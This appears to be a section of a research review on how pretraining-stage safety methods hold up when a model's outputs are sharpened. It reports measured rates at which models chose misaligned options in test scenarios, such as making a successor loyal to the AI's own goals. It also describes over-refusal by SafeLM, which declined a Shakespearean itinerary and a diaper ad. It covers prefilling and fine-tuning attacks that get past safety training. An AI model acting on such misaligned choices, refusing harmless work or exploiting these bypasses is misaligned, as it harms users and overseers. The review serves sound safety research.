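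A filter can leave the harmful share of sharpened output almost unchanged if it catches varied, openly abusive text but misses a widely copied remark that contains no offensive words. In an earlier example, one harmful response had a probability of 10%, 3,000 other harmful responses shared 30%, and twelve safe responses had 5% each. If a filter removes the 3,000 rare responses, the harmful share under ordinary sampling falls from 40% to 14%. With α = 4, it stays at 57%, because the rare responses had contributed almost nothing to the sharpened distribution. A developer who checked only ordinary samples would conclude that the filter had removed most of the problem.

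*Beyond Safe Data* cites the technical reports for Llama 3 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025) as examples of developers removing toxic or otherwise harmful text before pretraining. It also cites studies that use filtering to suppress dangerous capabilities, such as those that could contribute to biological risks. One is a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering*. These references do not establish how much harmful text remains after filtering. Zhao and colleagues measured harmful response rates of 25% to 34% in pretrained Qwen3 models, so whatever filtering those models had was not enough by itself to make them safe to sharpen.

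### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

Filtering also discards information that people may need, such as the history of racial violence. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote unsafe web text instead of only deleting it. They scored each passage from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score. A language model then rewrote unsafe passages to explain why the content is harmful, using twelve styles such as podcasts and classroom lectures. In one case, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

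Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful passages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses. They also rewrote these dialogues as educational articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they inserted a special tag into harmful passages so the model would learn to associate the tag with such text.

They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on this data and report that the harmful-response rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss on standard benchmarks. This result comes from a combination of methods, and sharpening would probably affect each differently.

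Rewriting gives the model responsible ways to continue a passage about a harmful subject. But twelve styles of rewriting spread the probability over many continuations, so a single copied insult that the classifiers missed could still be more probable than any one of them. Rewriting also preserves facts by design, including hazardous ones. In the artificial drug world, when the researchers supplied the first token, models trained on rewritten text gave correct harmful answers 43% of the time, compared with 30.6% for filtering.

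The refusal dialogues address willingness more directly, since they teach a pretrained model to respond safely to harmful requests. Under their guidelines, the speaker should acknowledge the request, decline it, explain why it is harmful and offer an alternative where possible. These refusals are long and specific to each request, so the power distribution would favour them less than one-sentence refusals. A developer who expects people to use power sampling might therefore add some short, standard refusals to the data.

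The tags depend on a decoder called SafeBeam, which steers the model away from continuations likely to lead to a tag. *Beyond Safe Data* notes that the tags are much less effective without it, so replacing SafeBeam with a power sampler would remove most of this protection. A power sampler might be able to use the tags if it penalised responses in proportion to the tag's probability. The penalty would then act as the safety reward in the target derived earlier.

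### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Pretraining data contain a lot of text about AI systems, including science fiction about hostile machines and research papers about AI deception. Tice and colleagues tested whether this text affects how a model behaves when it is prompted as an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, varying the text about AI.

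For one model, they filtered out text about AI with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. For others, they kept the natural text and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the training tokens. These were articles, stories and research papers about an AI system that faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly.

The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the misaligned option.

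| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered data contained too little about AI in high-stakes situations for the model to learn what an AI should do in them. Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and then rejects it, so the model learns about both options.

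The documents had to be fairly specific. Fiction about friendly AI characters in ordinary situations worked much less well, although Tice and colleagues say much of the difference may be because the main documents matched the test questions more closely. The main documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

In principle, sharpening should help a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. When the answer is a single letter, lowering the temperature and using the power distribution have essentially the same effect. If a model chose the misaligned option with probability 9% on every question, α = 4 would reduce this to about 0.01%, but it would reduce a probability of 45% only to 31%. An average of 9% could also come from a model that almost always chooses the misaligned option on 9% of the questions and almost never on the rest, and sharpening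 would hardly change that model's score.

The effect on free text is harder to predict because a responsible response can take thousands of forms, and a single common harmful reply could be more probable than any one of them.

The training modestly reduced general ability. After identical post-training, the models with added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven benchmarks than the models with ordinary data. The effect on behaviour persisted after post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the post-trained model with added documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data.

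Developers can also add such documents late. When Tice and colleagues added them only during a final, extra billion tokens of training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. A developer could therefore treat an existing pretrained model this way before releasing it for others to sharpen. OpenAI has explored a related approach, mid-training on synthetic documents that describe aligned behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite a March 2026 post about it by Korbak and colleagues on OpenAI's alignment research blog.

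These tests measure how an AI system behaves when its own power or survival is at stake, not whether it helps a user write a scam message. The results below suggest that this kind of data does little to prevent such help.

### Safety checks written into the training text

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes teaching a model to check its own text as it writes. The researchers divided their pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, they inserted a label from a small safety classifier, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" followed by a category such as violence. They ended the text after any unsafe label, so the model learned to stop after writing something harmful.

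The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens. On JB-Completions, a test that asks pretrained models to complete harmful text, the harmful-response rate was 9.89% with ordinary pretraining and 2.92% with the safety reflections. A variant that added a short hint about how each passage connects to the next lowered the rate to 1.01%.

A lower temperature should make the model's verdicts more decisive. If the model has just written a harmful passage and gives "Unsafe" a probability of 70%, then at temperature 1/4 it would give this verdict 97% of the time and stop. If the probability were 30%, it would stop only 3% of the time. A lower temperature therefore helps if the model usually labels harmful text correctly, and makes matters worse if it usually doesn't.

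The power distribution favors "Unsafe" over "Safe" because "Unsafe" ends the response, while "Safe" can lead to many different continuations. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely continuations after "Safe". With α = 4, the model would then almost always stop, even if the probability of "Unsafe" was only 30% before sharpening. The same effect could cut off harmless text. If the model gave "Unsafe" a probability of just 1% after an innocent passage, the power distribution would raise it to about 91%.

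Practical samplers may avoid most of these false alarms. At temperature 1/4, only about one draft in 100 million would contain this particular false alarm, so a sampler that chooses among such drafts would almost never encounter it. The correct verdict that started at 30% would appear in about 3% of drafts. A poor approximation to the power distribution may therefore work better here than exact sampling from it.

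### Safety mid-training

Zhao and colleagues continued training pretrained models on a mixture of safety and general tasks. They started with about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them harmless. For each prompt, the pretrained model itself wrote a short document about the task, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences of answering and the best way to respond. It then wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer. It could see a reference answer while writing, and a larger model rejected poor results. The same format covered a mathematics problem and a request for help with stealing passwords, so the training treated safety as part of ordinary reasoning.

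The table shows the share of harmful responses under greedy decoding, averaged over seven collections of harmful requests. The last four rows show models after instruction tuning on general examples alone. For two of these rows, Zhao and colleagues further trained the same pretrained Qwen3 models on data from Maini and colleagues and from Tice and colleagues as a comparison.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
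|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 30.4% | 34.1% | 25.4% |
| Safety mid-training | 8.4% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Ordinary pretraining, then general tuning | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Data from Maini and colleagues, then general tuning | 37.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| Data from Tice and colleagues, then general tuning | 28.0% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Safety mid-training, then general tuning | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

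The first two rows are the best available evidence that a pretraining-stage method can still work after sharpening. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a method that only made harmful responses somewhat rarer might not have changed these results. Safety mid-training must have changed which tokens were most likely on many of the requests. Zhao and colleagues do not compare greedy decoding with ordinary sampling, so their results do not show whether sharpening made the mid-trained models even safer.

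The models also became better at ordinary tasks, so inability does not explain their improvement in safety. Qwen3-4B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 73.1. However, part of both gains may come from the test format. Every test began with an instruction to be a helpful and safe assistant that thinks before it responds, and the mid-training data contained many similar instructions, which the original pretrained models had not been trained on.

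The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other two methods, because Tice and colleagues designed their documents to influence an AI system's own conduct, and Maini and colleagues built their data for pretraining a model from scratch. When the instruction tuning included an equal mixture of safety and general examples, both kinds of data did lower the rates, which were 4.6% to 12.4%, compared with 10.8% to 17.2% for ordinary pretraining. Safety mid-training still had the lowest rates, at 3.4% to 8.9%.

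The power distribution could give worse results than greedy decoding, because a mid-trained model is supposed to reason about a request before refusing it, and this reasoning can vary widely. The power distribution could then favour a short harmful reply, although a model that always reasons first would rarely give one.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning, which may work partly by sharpening the starting model. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 5,000 prompts, using either a mixture of safety and general tasks or general tasks alone. Leaving out the safety tasks and their rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 percentage points for the ordinary Qwen3-4B but by only 1.4 points for the mid-trained version. This is only indirect evidence about sharpening, because the reward came from a judge and not from the model's own probabilities. But it suggests that safety learned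 before post-training can survive later training for other goals.

The method needs little data and compute compared with pretraining. It uses about 200 million tokens, and training the four-billion-parameter model took nine hours on four GPUs. Generating and checking the data took three to five days for each model size.

### Needless refusals

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, and sharpening could make this worse. *Beyond Safe Data* describes two such refusals by SafeLM. When a user asked for a Japan itinerary in a Shakespearean style, the model replied that the style was not culturally appropriate. It also refused to write an advertisement for a comfortable diaper, saying that it does not promote products, especially those for children.

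The researchers also gave 300 ordinary requests to three models and asked another language model to judge whether the responses were helpful. SafeLM was unhelpful about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary model and 4% for the model with safety reflections. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as avoiding commas, SafeLM scored 13%, about half the score of the other two. *Beyond Safe Data* attributes the low scores to SafeLM refusing far too many harmless requests.

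SafeLM did better than the ordinary model when a judge compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, winning 38% of the time versus 23%. SafeLM had also trained on about six times as many tokens as the ordinary model and had different post-training, so we can't attribute all its refusals to safer pretraining data. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that over-refusal made SafeLM modestly less helpful.

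The effect of sharpening on these refusals depends on the method. Suppose a model refuses to write the diaper advertisement 5% of the time, always in the same sentence, and otherwise writes one of 1,000 equally likely advertisements. At temperature 1/4, the refusal would almost disappear if the advertisements all opened the same way and the refusal opened differently. The power distribution with α = 4 would instead produce the refusal more than 99.9% of the time. SafeLM's actual refusals included several sentences of explanation, so the power distribution would amplify them less.

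The short, standard refusals that best withstand power sampling on harmful requests are therefore also the most likely to replace useful answers to harmless ones. Preventing this requires training on both kinds of request, so that refusals become extremely improbable on harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues varied the mixture and found that mid-training on harmful prompts alone reduced the harmful-response rate to zero, but sharply increased needless refusals and worsened performance on ordinary tasks. A mixture with about 25% harmful prompts gave the best balance. They measured this under greedy decoding, so a developer planning to use power sampling would need to test the mixture again.

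### Whether post-training is enough

Developers could reasonably skip all of these methods and rely on post-training. They need it anyway to make a useful chatbot, and they can revise it without repeating months of pretraining. It also works well on direct requests. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the model with ordinary pretraining gave almost no harmful responses to such requests after instruction tuning that included safety examples. If that tuning makes a refusal the most probable response, sharpening should make refusal even more likely.

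Early training can also lose its effect if post-training does not continue it. The researchers tested models with a prefilling attack, in which they supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

| Where the safety reflections appeared | Harmful responses after prefilling |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 65% |
| Post-training only | 18% |
| Both | 7% |

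Reflections in pretraining made no difference unless post-training also used them. Adding them to post-training alone gave most of the benefit.

The same results show the weakness of relying on ordinary post-training. The model that refused nearly every direct request still gave harmful responses 64% of the time when someone else had written the opening of the response. Ordinary safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, and sharpening can't favour a stock refusal once the response is past the point where one would appear. It would instead strengthen whichever continuation of the harmful answer was already most likely. Training that also shapes those continuations should be more useful here, and the fall from 18% to 7% is some evidence that starting in pretraining helps.

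Post-training also offers no protection when people download a pretrained model and sharpen it directly, but safety built into the pretrained weights would still apply.

That protection is much weaker against someone willing to retrain the model. *Beyond Safe Data* tested how a model with safety reflections responded after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Its harmful-response rate was 7% when the developer was assumed to control the fine-tuning service and could mix in some safety examples, but 79.5% without those safeguards. A developer who publishes pretrained weights can therefore use methods like reflections and safety mid-training to reduce the risk from people who only sharpen the model. Against people who may also retrain it, filtering out the most dangerous knowledge is more promising, because they would have to find that knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model.
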